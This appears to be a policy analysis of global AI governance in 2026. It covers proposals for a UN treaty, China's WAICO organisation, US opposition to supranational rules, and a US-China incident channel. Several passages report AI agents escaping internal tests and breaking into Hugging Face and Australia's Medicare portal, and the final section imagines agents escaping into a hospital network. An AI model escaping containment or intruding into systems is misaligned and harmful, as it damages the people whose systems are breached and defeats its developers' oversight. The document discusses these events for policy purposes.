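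Frontier AI shares one of these advantages, because few companies build it. In other ways it is more like fossil fuels, since governments expect great economic and military value from it and it has no harmless substitute. Limits on what developers may build would therefore probably fare as Kyoto did. Duties to test models and report incidents cost much less and leave the product on the market, so the ozone timetable is a better guide to those.

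### What a first convention and protocol could contain

No government has published a draft UN instrument. The most detailed outline is in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026), a paper from New York University's Center on International Cooperation that Norway supported. It proposes a "Global AI Governance Roadmap", a single framework with six annexes on the evaluation of frontier models, information integrity, access to AI infrastructure, the use of AI by public authorities, the compatibility of national rules, and options for organising the institutions.

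The plan takes 24 months. The first six are for consultations and agreeing on the annexes. A year of thematic meetings follows, with technical briefs from the Scientific Panel. The last six months are for writing a first draft, a negotiating text and a final version for the General Assembly.

Two parts of the plan conflict with resolution 79/325. Camelli and de Mooij acknowledge that the Global Dialogue is a "non-negotiating format", so it would need a new mandate to negotiate their text. They also want the Panel to recommend benchmarks for developing and deploying models responsibly, which would be hard to reconcile with its duty to stay non-prescriptive. The plan is also behind schedule. It called for political agreement on the structure at the Geneva meeting in July, but the co-chairs did not mention annexes in their points of convergence.

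The Roadmap is not clearly a treaty either. One annex is a declaration, another is a set of guidelines and a third is an options paper. But governments could put the parts on AI security into a convention and one protocol. The sketch below shows how they might divide the work between the two.

| Subject | Framework convention | First protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Defines frontier AI and a serious AI incident | Lists the capability thresholds that trigger duties |
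| Testing | Parties ensure that their developers test for severe risks | Sets common tests, risk categories and minimum disclosure |
| Incidents | Parties keep a monitored contact point and warn affected states promptly | Fixes a deadline and the contents of a warning |
| Compatible rules | Parties agree to cooperate | Sets out when one party must accept another's test results |
| Support | Parties agree to help states that lack capacity | Creates a fund for evaluators and shared computing power |
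| Institutions | Creates a regular meeting of the parties and a secretariat | Adds national reports and a procedure for non-compliance |

The protocol's rows on testing, compatible rules and support draw on three of Camelli and de Mooij's annexes. It omits their annexes on information integrity and public administration because these have little to do with severe cross-border harm. The incident rules respond to what Bengio, Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council to do.

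Australia's experience shows how such a treaty would work. Suppose the United States and Australia had both ratified the two texts, and the protocol set a 72-hour deadline. The duty would have fallen on the United States, because OpenAI is a company and could not be a party. The United States would have needed a domestic law requiring developers to report serious incidents, and an office to pass the reports on. OpenAI would have had to tell that office about the Medicare intrusion soon after discovering it, and the office would have told its Australian counterpart. If the United States had not met its duty, Australia could have made a formal legal claim against it.

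The treaty would not have helped before OpenAI noticed the intrusion, because a deadline can only start at discovery. Neither text would require international inspectors at first, but the parties could add them later if they found a workable version of the IAEA's system.

### Why supporters want a treaty

The main argument for a binding UN treaty is that it imposes equal duties on its parties. This gives each state less reason to regulate more loosely than its rivals, because every party accepts the rules on condition that the others do. A treaty also applies to countries that have no frontier AI developer today but may have one in five years.

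The burden of a treaty would currently fall on very few states. American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, and more than 150 countries have none, according to ITU figures that Camelli and de Mooij cite. Most governments would therefore take on few obligations, and they would gain new rights to warnings, to test results and to a legal claim when another state breaks the rules.

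Mottley explained what those rights would mean to a small state. According to allAfrica, she agreed in Bridgetown that an AI company should pay if its agent broke into a Barbadian bank. She also agreed that her government should have a "kill switch", a way to shut off a company's models during an emergency, and wanted this to be a condition of sale. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a large AI company could refuse to sell there on those terms. Refusing would be harder if a hundred countries had agreed to the same clause.

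A second argument is that rules made through the UN would have more legitimacy. Camelli and de Mooij count 118 countries that take part in none of the existing international initiatives on AI governance. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the Geneva meeting, roughly two thirds of the delegations, had never before joined any discussion of AI. The OECD and the G7 can set technical standards faster, as Camelli and de Mooij accept, but most countries have no seat in either. A global rule on testing or incident reports also depends on ministries and courts in every country to apply it, and they have less reason to do so if a group of rich countries made the rule without them.

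Supporters also expect treaty rules to outlast a change of government. In the United States, an executive order President Biden issued in October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. The Express Tribune noted that technology executives hosted by Trump in September 2026 agreed to a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety, but any of them can abandon it without breaking a law.

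Governments do leave treaties, but leaving takes time. The United States quit the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. The treaty's terms delayed each departure and made it public, which is a modest protection. The treaty also continued to bind its other parties, whereas an American executive order on AI had no foreign parties to keep it in force. Laws that a state passes to carry out a treaty add some protection, because a new president usually cannot repeal them alone.

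### Is the process too slow?

The ozone timetable of more than seven years was good by diplomatic standards. The Scientific Panel found that the complexity of the tasks AI can do has been doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, it would double at least a dozen times over the same period, and any capability threshold negotiators set at the start would be useless by the end.

Supporters have a good answer on thresholds. Negotiators can put technical details in annexes that the parties update without a new treaty. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds vote can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the change binds every party, including those that voted against it. States can also write the convention and its protocols at the same time. The General Assembly told negotiators of its planned convention on international tax cooperation to prepare two protocols alongside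 the main text.

States can also conclude a narrow treaty very quickly. The nuclear reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government was slow to tell its neighbours. IAEA members adopted a Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident exactly five months later, and it entered into force that October. The problem was much the same as Australia's in 2026. However, Chernobyl contaminated much of Europe, and IAEA experts had already written guidelines for the drafters to build on. The known AI incidents have been far less harmful, and AI has no equivalent of the IAEA. A notification treaty seems achievable within two years if the leading powers want one. A full convention does not seem achievable within Guterres's single year, although states could agree on a non-binding framework in that time.

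### Would consensus empty the text?

UN negotiators usually look for consensus, so any determined government can insist on weaker wording before it agrees. The United States refused binding targets in the climate talks, so the 1992 convention gave industrialised countries only the aim of returning emissions to 1990 levels. An AI convention could end up with an equally weak duty to "promote" safe development. Governments might then point to it as proof that they had acted, which would make it worse than having no convention.

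Supporters of framework conventions reply that they are supposed to start out general. The ozone convention was weak too, and the Montreal Protocol followed within three years. But a weak first text leads to a strong second one only if governments become more worried or the costs fall, and starting with a general convention doesn't ensure either.

Supporters of binding rules can also start negotiations without consensus. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted by 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start work on a cybercrime convention that the United States and EU members opposed. The opponents joined the talks to influence the result, and the Assembly adopted the treaty without a vote in December 2024. A majority can therefore draw reluctant powers into negotiations, although it cannot stop them from trying to narrow the text.

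Deciding which subjects the convention should cover involves a similar trade-off. A package like Camelli and de Mooij's, with computing access and help for public authorities, would benefit developing countries, and the Bridgetown Call suggests that they would insist on it. But each added subject would also bring more disputes and more chances to trade away the security rules. Putting incident notification and testing in the convention and leaving most other subjects to separate protocols would limit that risk, but this approach would need a credible promise of funding from the start.

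### What if the leading AI powers stay out?

US opposition is the most serious difficulty, because a treaty binds only its parties. Trump told the General Assembly that his government rejected outright any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). An AFP report in The Express Tribune called international regulation little more than a "pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead in AI.

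The General Assembly gave negotiators a mandate for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in December 2016, and 122 states voted for the finished text seven months later. The negotiations were quick and the text was strongly worded, partly because the nuclear-armed states had stayed away. None of those states has joined, so the treaty has not obliged any state to give up nuclear weapons.

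Supporters of an AI treaty have two replies, the first of which relies on market access. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside it, giving those countries a reason to join. Parties to an AI protocol could likewise ban the sale of frontier models that have not passed the common tests. American developers would then face the rules abroad even if the United States never ratified the protocol. This could work if the EU, India and Japan took part, since few companies would give up all three markets. It would do much less about models that anyone can download or systems that a company uses internally. OpenAI's agents, for example, were in internal training and testing when they broke out.

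The other reply is that governments change their minds and can join a treaty later. China and France stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for 24 years before joining in 1992. If the text were finished, a future American administration could sign it without renegotiating, and in the meantime the other parties could set up contact points and train evaluators. Negotiators can allow for late joiners by letting the convention enter into force after a few dozen ratifications. They should be wary of a Kyoto-style threshold, such as a minimum share of the world's AI computing power. It would prevent the treaty from taking effect without the countries that matter most, but in the case of AI it would also give the United States a veto, which it does not have in the General Assembly.

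## China's support for the UN and its new organisation in Shanghai

A treaty on frontier AI would need China almost as much as it would need the United States. China's position looks more favourable because its diplomats say the UN should lead on AI governance. But WAICO, the organisation China founded in July 2026, is outside the UN system, and China has promised far more about access to AI than about its dangers.

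### What China means by "the main channel"

President Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles, in October 2023. It called for AI to remain under human control and for states to respect each other's sovereignty when they supply AI products abroad. It opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development and supported talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, traces WAICO to the Initiative's ideas of national sovereignty and AI as a global public good.

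A longer plan followed in July 2025. Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opens by calling both the opportunities and the risks of AI unprecedented. Only one of its 13 points is specifically about safety. That point calls for states to test for risks, share information about threats and prepare for emergencies. The plan also backed the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, which the General Assembly created a month later.

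In June 2026 the Chinese government published a white paper, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*. At its launch, Zhou Haibing of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said China supported the UN as "the main channel" for governing AI. He also rejected closed and exclusive models of development (Zhao, 2026, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*).

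The term "main channel" puts the UN first but leaves room for other bodies, and it leaves open whether UN rules should be binding. The UN suits China well because developing countries hold most of the votes in the General Assembly and China has a veto in the Security Council. The AI resolution that China steered through the Assembly in July 2024 was about helping countries build capacity and contained no call to restrain models. China can therefore support the UN fully without accepting limits on its own developers.

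Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, spent much of his speech to the Security Council on 23 September 2026 criticising what he called "small circles". According to Xinhua, he said that every country had the right to choose its own AI technology, products and services. He argued that exclusive groups that force countries to take sides would slow technical progress and harm smaller states. They would also split technical standards and leave systems incompatible, which he considered a serious danger to global security. He was clearly criticising the United States, though not by name. It restricts exports of advanced chips to China and encourages its partners to do the same.

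The argument about standards has some merit, because a warning from one country may be of little use to another if the two test models differently and disagree about what counts as an incident. But restricting who can buy chips is also one of the few existing ways to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, and Fu offered no replacement.

### Loss of control and military AI

Fu asked governments to improve regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to address both risks that arise within AI itself and risks that follow from its use. He also wanted firm action against terrorists and criminal gangs that misuse AI. Risks within AI itself presumably include loss of control, but Xinhua does not report him using that term or mentioning the breaches at Hugging Face and elsewhere that led France to call the meeting.

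Chinese officials take the subject seriously at home. The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a national standards committee issued in September 2025, names loss of control as a risk to prevent. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Xi promised better laws, standards and ethical guidelines to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable, according to Caixin Global. But China has not proposed an international threshold at which a developer would have to stop or warn others.

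Fu called for caution on military AI to avoid miscalculation and an arms race. He opposed indiscriminate attacks and deliberate attacks on civilians, and said humans must always make the final decision. That sounds close to a call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but China has for years used a definition of such weapons in UN talks that is so narrow that few real systems would qualify.

### How WAICO is supposed to work

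China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. The diplomat Ma Zhaoxu said at the time that it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines (Outlook Business, *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*). That autumn, Xi Jinping promoted the idea at the summit of Asia-Pacific economies in South Korea, where the United States skipped the leaders' meeting (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Twenty-nine states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026.

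Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has gone through the agreement article by article. It sets four purposes:

- developing human-centred AI that is available to everyone
- widening international cooperation in an open and non-discriminatory environment
- narrowing the gap between countries in access to AI
- addressing the risks of AI together, while promoting AI that is safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy

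WAICO's functions are to match supply with demand among its members, build capacity, encourage open-source work, and align members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Another is to promote "convergence with the process within the U.N. framework". Article 3 limits WAICO's work to civilian AI, as the General Assembly did for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.

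WAICO has a Council, which makes decisions at an annual session, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council elects a chair with regard to geographical balance. Two thirds of the members must be present at a session, and they try to reach consensus. If every effort to do so fails, two thirds of those present and voting can decide. With 38 members, a session would need 26 present, and 18 votes could then pass a decision. China has one vote and, according to Magliveras's account of the rules, no veto.

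Members pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for postal services, and the Council can consider how much each can afford. WAICO can also earn revenue from projects and accept money from companies, individuals and other organisations. The Council must approve these gifts, which may not distort WAICO's purposes. A Chinese AI company could still become a large donor if enough members agreed.

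Magliveras thinks WAICO could issue legally binding principles and guidelines without a further treaty, which seems optimistic. International organisations have only the powers their members give them, and the functions he lists are to align rules, build consensus and share good practice. None of the articles he describes makes the Council's standards binding on members. A rule requiring developers to test their models would probably need a new agreement, or at least much clearer authority. On Abbott and colleagues' three dimensions, WAICO's treaty is binding, but its commitments on AI safety are imprecise and it delegates little authority over members' conduct.

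WAICO's link to the UN is also loose. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) calls WAICO an "independent" organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, as many international bodies say they do. It does not put WAICO under the General Assembly or give the UN a say in its decisions. WAICO may cooperate with other international organisations, so it could later sign a formal relationship agreement with the UN, as the World Health Organization has.

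### Who has signed and who has ratified

Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). This brought the total to 37 states, most of them in Asia and Africa. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that these states have nearly half the world's population. On current figures the share is nearer 40%, and more than two fifths of those people live in China.

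The first 37 signatories did not include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea or any member of the EU. Some other absences are harder to explain by loyalty to the United States. India, Egypt and the United Arab Emirates had not signed, although they belong to the BRICS group of emerging economies with China. Thailand had not signed either, although its prime minister spoke at the Shanghai conference. Türkiye, Singapore and Barbados were also missing, though all three pressed for more action through the UN that autumn.

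Russia joined on the first day, with Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy chief of staff in President Vladimir Putin's office, signing for it. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists five other RCC members that signed alongside Russia: Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. Russia has no special position under the rules that Magliveras describes, but the organisation's format is close to what Russia asked for at the Security Council. Only states are members, they look for consensus first, and each keeps control of its own regulation. Membership also gives Russia a place in an AI organisation when Western governments exclude it from most of theirs.

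China's legislature approved ratification of the WAICO agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Three days later, the foreign ministry said that China was the first state to ratify and that WAICO had 38 founding members, Xinhua reported. The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force.

The low threshold lets WAICO start early, but possibly with very few members. If only three states had ratified, two of them could hold a Council session and make decisions. Magliveras fears that this would amount to a bilateral arrangement.

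SESEC wrote after the July signings that WAICO's leadership was unsettled. In its November statement, the ministry still described WAICO as in preparation and said China would work to make it operational. The statement did not include the name of a Secretariat head or a date for a first Council session.

### What China has bound itself to do

The WAICO agreement is the only treaty among China's texts on AI, and most of the duties it places on members concern running the organisation.

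| Text | What it obliges China to do | What it only endorses |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Nothing in law | Human control of AI, respect for sovereignty, UN talks on an institution |
| Action plan, 2025 | Nothing in law | Risk testing, sharing information on threats, the UN's two AI bodies |
| White paper, 2026 | Nothing in law | The UN as main channel, open models of development |
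| Security Council statement, 2026 | Nothing in law | Emergency response, humans keeping the final decision on military force |
| WAICO agreement, once in force | Pay its contributions, follow the voting rules, give a year's notice before leaving | Safe and trustworthy AI, compatible standards, convergence with the UN process |

Before the agreement enters into force, China's only duty is not to defeat its purpose, which is easy because the purposes are so broad.

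China's most precise promises are about assistance. Caixin Global reports that Xi pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, centres for applying AI with groups such as the African Union and the Arab League, and a Chinese weather warning system for 30 countries. These commitments are voluntary, but anyone can count the training places. The number is modest, since each of WAICO's other 37 members would receive only about 27 places a year if China shared them equally.

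### A body for countries outside the Western groups

Many governments want access to AI more urgently than they want rules for it. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations before the Geneva Dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. WAICO meets that demand. None of its first 37 signatories belongs to the OECD or the G7, where much of the existing guidance on AI originated, but each has a vote equal to China's in WAICO.

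*人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily, makes this case. It describes developing countries as seriously under-represented and governance as fragmented, and argues that cooperation cannot wait. China can fairly claim to have moved quickly. Less than a year passed between Li's proposal and the signing ceremony, whereas negotiators of the High Seas Treaty needed more than five years to agree on a text.

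Members have given their own reasons for joining. Ethiopia's technology ministry said that membership reflected its commitment to AI, digital transformation and international technology cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked in Shanghai for wider access to advanced models and computing power, Caixin Global reports.

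Capacity also matters for security. Even in Australia, a rich country with experienced staff, officials were slow to pass on news of the Medicare intrusion. A government with no trained specialists might never notice an intrusion. WAICO could usefully train people to test models and protect networks, which neither the Scientific Panel nor the Global Dialogue is equipped to do.

### Chinese influence

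WAICO's critics doubt that equal votes will mean equal influence. China proposed the organisation, hosts it, ratified first and is the only member with frontier AI companies. Tanner and colleagues cite the Scientific Panel's finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Because the United States is not a member, a service that matches supply with demand would mostly match Chinese suppliers with foreign customers.

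SESEC compares the pattern to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, and leaves open whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards. Members could adopt them without a vote, because a ministry that trains its staff in China and builds its services on Chinese models will find it convenient to use Chinese tests too.

China responds that membership is open to every state and that it opposes making countries choose sides. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips and minerals, in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Its president then offered to host a regional office for WAICO, so members evidently do not have to give up American partners. They could still become dependent on China, but that danger comes more from China's share of the technology than from anything in the agreement, and poorer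 countries would face it even if WAICO did not exist. The choice of the first head of the Secretariat and the share of the budget that comes from Chinese sources will be better evidence of who controls WAICO than the voting rules are.

### Thin security content

The objection that WAICO does little for AI security is stronger. Addressing risks is one of its four purposes, but none of the functions Magliveras lists covers incident reporting, testing frontier models or capability thresholds. The 2025 action plan had mentioned emergency response and sharing information on threats, and Ma had expected the organisation to start with guidelines. But by the signing, according to SESEC, the three priorities were capacity-building, matching supply with demand, and support for the UN.

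A plausible reason is that China is the only member with frontier developers, so a strict WAICO rule on frontier AI would restrict Chinese companies but not their American competitors. China would gain more from negotiating such rules with the United States, either at the UN or in the narrow bilateral talks the two countries have begun.

China replies that development and security deserve equal weight, and that countries cannot govern a technology they do not have. This is reasonable, but some kinds of access create security risks. WAICO encourages open-source AI, and once a developer publishes a model's weights (the files that contain what it has learned), nobody can recall them and users can remove the safeguards. This does little harm while the models are weak. But members would need to agree on when a model is too dangerous to publish, for example because it could help someone make a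 biological weapon, and the agreement as Magliveras describes it sets no such limit.

### Is WAICO a rival to the UN?

Tanner and colleagues see WAICO as part of a Chinese ambition to build an "alternative institutional structure" for AI governance. China's own words give this reading some support. In its 2023 Initiative, China backed discussions within the UN about a new institution, but it then founded one outside the UN. Parts of WAICO's work also duplicate the UN's. More than 20 countries, including China, have joined a UN network for building AI capacity, and Guterres said in Shanghai that the UN would soon propose a global fund for AI development, according to Caixin Global.

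China points to the clause on convergence with the UN process and notes that supporting the UN is one of WAICO's three priorities. Guterres also attended the signing. The next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Either he did not regard the organisation as hostile to the UN, or he thought it better to engage with it than to stay away.

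But Guterres's presence gave WAICO no UN mandate, which only member states could provide. In the same speech he said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries" and that every nation needed a seat at the table. Any nation can join WAICO with the Council's approval, but about four fifths of the UN's members have not. Guterres also asked for mutually recognised standards for testing models, identifying risks and assigning liability, according to Caixin Global. WAICO could take up that request as part of its task of aligning standards, but its members have no obligation to do so.

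Magliveras instead criticises the UN, arguing that it should have regulated AI globally and has failed to, so newcomers will try to take its place. He also expects WAICO's work to influence the Global Dialogue if it produces real rules. That influence could help or hinder the UN. WAICO's 38 members make up a fifth of the General Assembly, and are nearly half the number of states that voted to open negotiations on the cybercrime convention in 2019. If they agreed a common position on incident reporting, they could bring a UN treaty much closer. They could also use their votes to keep the UN's work on AI focused on development. Fu told the Security Council that he wanted a global framework with broad consensus soon, but he did not say whether it should be binding.

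## The United States' preference for national control, coalitions and direct deals

China praises the UN but founded its new AI organisation outside it. The United States says it does not want the UN to govern AI at all. It prefers to supervise its own companies, work with chosen partners on supply chains and specific threats, and deal with China directly. This position is fairly new, since American diplomats were leading the UN's work on AI in early 2024.

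### From sponsor to opponent

On 21 March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI. The Biden administration had drafted it, and more than 120 states, including China, co-sponsored it. It encouraged states to promote testing AI systems before deployment and credited the UN with a unique contribution to building global consensus. The resolution was not binding and did not cover military AI, but it shows that the US government was then happy for the UN to set out common expectations.

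In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration supported cooperation among like-minded nations, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*. But it complained that too many international efforts had promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, or had come under the influence of Chinese companies.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, took this message to the Security Council in September 2025, rejecting "centralized control and global governance of AI". According to Klare (2025), in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, many other speakers wanted formal limits on military AI, so Kratsios was refusing international oversight of military uses too.

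The United States soon opposed the UN's scientific work as well. It had let resolution 79/325 pass without a vote in August 2025, but in February 2026 it voted against appointing the Scientific Panel's 40 members. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to two, with Paraguay casting the other vote against.

Kratsios gave his fullest explanation at the AI summit in New Delhi on 20 February, as New India Abroad reported in *U.S. 'totally' rejects global AI governance*. He argued that a focus on speculative risks protects the companies that already lead, keeps developing countries out of the AI economy, and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyrannical control". He also accused the UN's Global Dialogue of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear", months before its first session in Geneva. The United States still endorsed the summit's final declaration, which was voluntary.

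Trump made the same case to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026. He attacked a "globalist scheme" and compared people who warn that AI could kill everyone to those who had warned about global warming (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). He refused to "stifle growth" of AI, which he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution. Kratsios made the same argument at the Security Council the next day.

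Trump was a little more cautious at the summit of Asia-Pacific economies (APEC) in Shenzhen on 19 November. He said that "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI, had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Reports differ on what kind of regulation he then opposed. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him as rejecting "robust regulation", while Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) says he opposed "globalist" regulation. The second version fits his record better, because his government claims a great deal of power over AI companies at home.

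### Control at home

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to give the federal government their models before release for cybersecurity and national security checks. Companies take part voluntarily, Nextgov reports. But in September Trump wrote on social media that his administration had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and he singled out Amodei of Anthropic. According to Roytburg, the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the administration had stalled the release of the company's Mythos model.

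The American government therefore objects less to controlling AI than to letting anyone else control it. National control has advantages because officials can act within days and see classified intelligence, and American courts have jurisdiction over the companies. But other governments find American decisions hard to predict. A foreign ministry cannot tell which tests an American model passed, or whether officials held it back because it was dangerous or because they had quarrelled with its developer.

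### What the United States accepts abroad

Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, said at an Atlantic Council event in June 2026 that the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he saw potential benefits in working with other countries on "real-world harms", such as cyber threats, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. He added that the administration had not yet decided how to do this.

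The intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal that same month was a real-world harm of this kind, yet Australia, a close US ally, learned of it from OpenAI twelve weeks later. Helberg's distinction is sensible, but it needs a procedure for applying it.

The administration has done more to build coalitions around the supply chain. It launched Pax Silica in December 2025, and Japan, South Korea and Singapore were among the first to sign its declaration. Kazakhstan and India joined later, India in February 2026. An executive order of July 2025 set up a separate programme to export packages of American chips, models and applications. Countries that build their public services on American technology have a practical reason to accept American conditions, which the United States can set without a treaty.

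The other half of this policy is to keep the best chips from China. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the most advanced chip Chinese buyers can get under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200. In mid-November the Commerce Department also tightened restrictions on Chinese companies that rent computing power in data centres abroad.

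Export controls may delay dangerous capabilities in China, but they do not affect what American companies build. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and Medicare ran on American computers during an American company's own tests, so neither Pax Silica nor the export programme would have made those incidents less likely.

### An AI system to enforce the ban on biological weapons

Trump himself has asked for international verification in one area, biological weapons. He told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. The effort would use an AI verification system "that everyone can trust", and he hoped the UN could play a constructive role.

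The offer was surprising, because the United States had rejected a draft verification protocol to the same treaty in 2001. Trump did not explain how the system would work. An AI model could plausibly compare research papers, trade records, satellite images and governments' own declarations, and flag inconsistencies for people to investigate, but it could not observe work inside a closed laboratory. States would also have to agree on which model to use and who could inspect it. China and Russia would probably not trust a model built by the United States alone.

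A year later, the idea had apparently not entered US–China diplomacy. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists eight results of the two presidents' September 2026 summit, and none mentions biological weapons. That same week, Amodei was still urging the Security Council to begin with a ban on using AI to develop such weapons. The proposal is useful mainly as a precedent, showing that this administration can consider international checks, and even a role for the UN, when the subject is narrow and the United States leads.

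### The September arrangement with China

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials held the first talks in September, during trade negotiations in the United States shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry called them the two countries' first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Biden administration had held only one round of AI talks with China, in Geneva in May 2024.

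Both governments published the results of the state visit on 26 September. The White House titled its version *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

| | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
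| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |

The White House said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Otherwise the passages match almost word for word, which suggests that diplomats negotiated them line by line. The matching wording makes it harder for either side to claim later that it promised something else.

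However, neither text obliges a government to report anything. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Kratsios also wrote on X that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

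### What came of the November round

Negotiators had left the details for November. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites a person involved on the Chinese side as saying that September's talks were too short to cover them. The commentary predicts that the two sides would discuss what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would also have to settle which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should follow if a side failed to report. The commentary also calls for more countries to have a voice, which is hard to reconcile with Kratsios's warning.

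Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who had pressed for the channel in the September talks, set out an American agenda on 10 November. According to Reuters' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command. He also said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue.

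That meeting, on 19 November, lasted an hour. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, but it doesn't mention a round of the dialogue. Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. Xinhua's account doesn't mention this agreement, so the claim rests on an American official's description of the conversation.

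On 24 November, a photo caption in Abiri (2026), *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a commentary in the Chinese magazine Caixin, still described the next round as set for November. It is unclear whether officials met in the last days of the month. Neither Bessent nor Xinhua reported any progress on thresholds, deadlines or staffing for the channel.

### How an incident channel would work

Some commentators have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The original was a teleprinter link that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in June 1963, after messages took hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. Operators at each end staffed it day and night and sent hourly test messages. Written text gave leaders time to think and left less room for mistranslation.

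A hotline lets leaders talk, but they also need to agree on when to use it. The United States and the Soviet Union did so in 1971, when each agreed to notify the other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. In 1987 they agreed to open centres in both capitals, which went on to exchange routine notices of events such as missile launches. An AI channel would also need a secure link, a definition of what to report, and trained people to send and receive the reports.

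Suppose an American developer's agents escape from a test and enter a Chinese hospital's network. The developer has to notice and tell the US government. A duty officer checks the event against the agreed definition and sends the Chinese office a notice of when the intrusion began, which systems it reached and how to block it. The Chinese office confirms receipt, warns the hospital and asks questions. Most importantly, the notice states that the intrusion was an accident. Without that statement, Chinese investigators would see an intrusion from American servers and could reasonably suspect an American intelligence agency.

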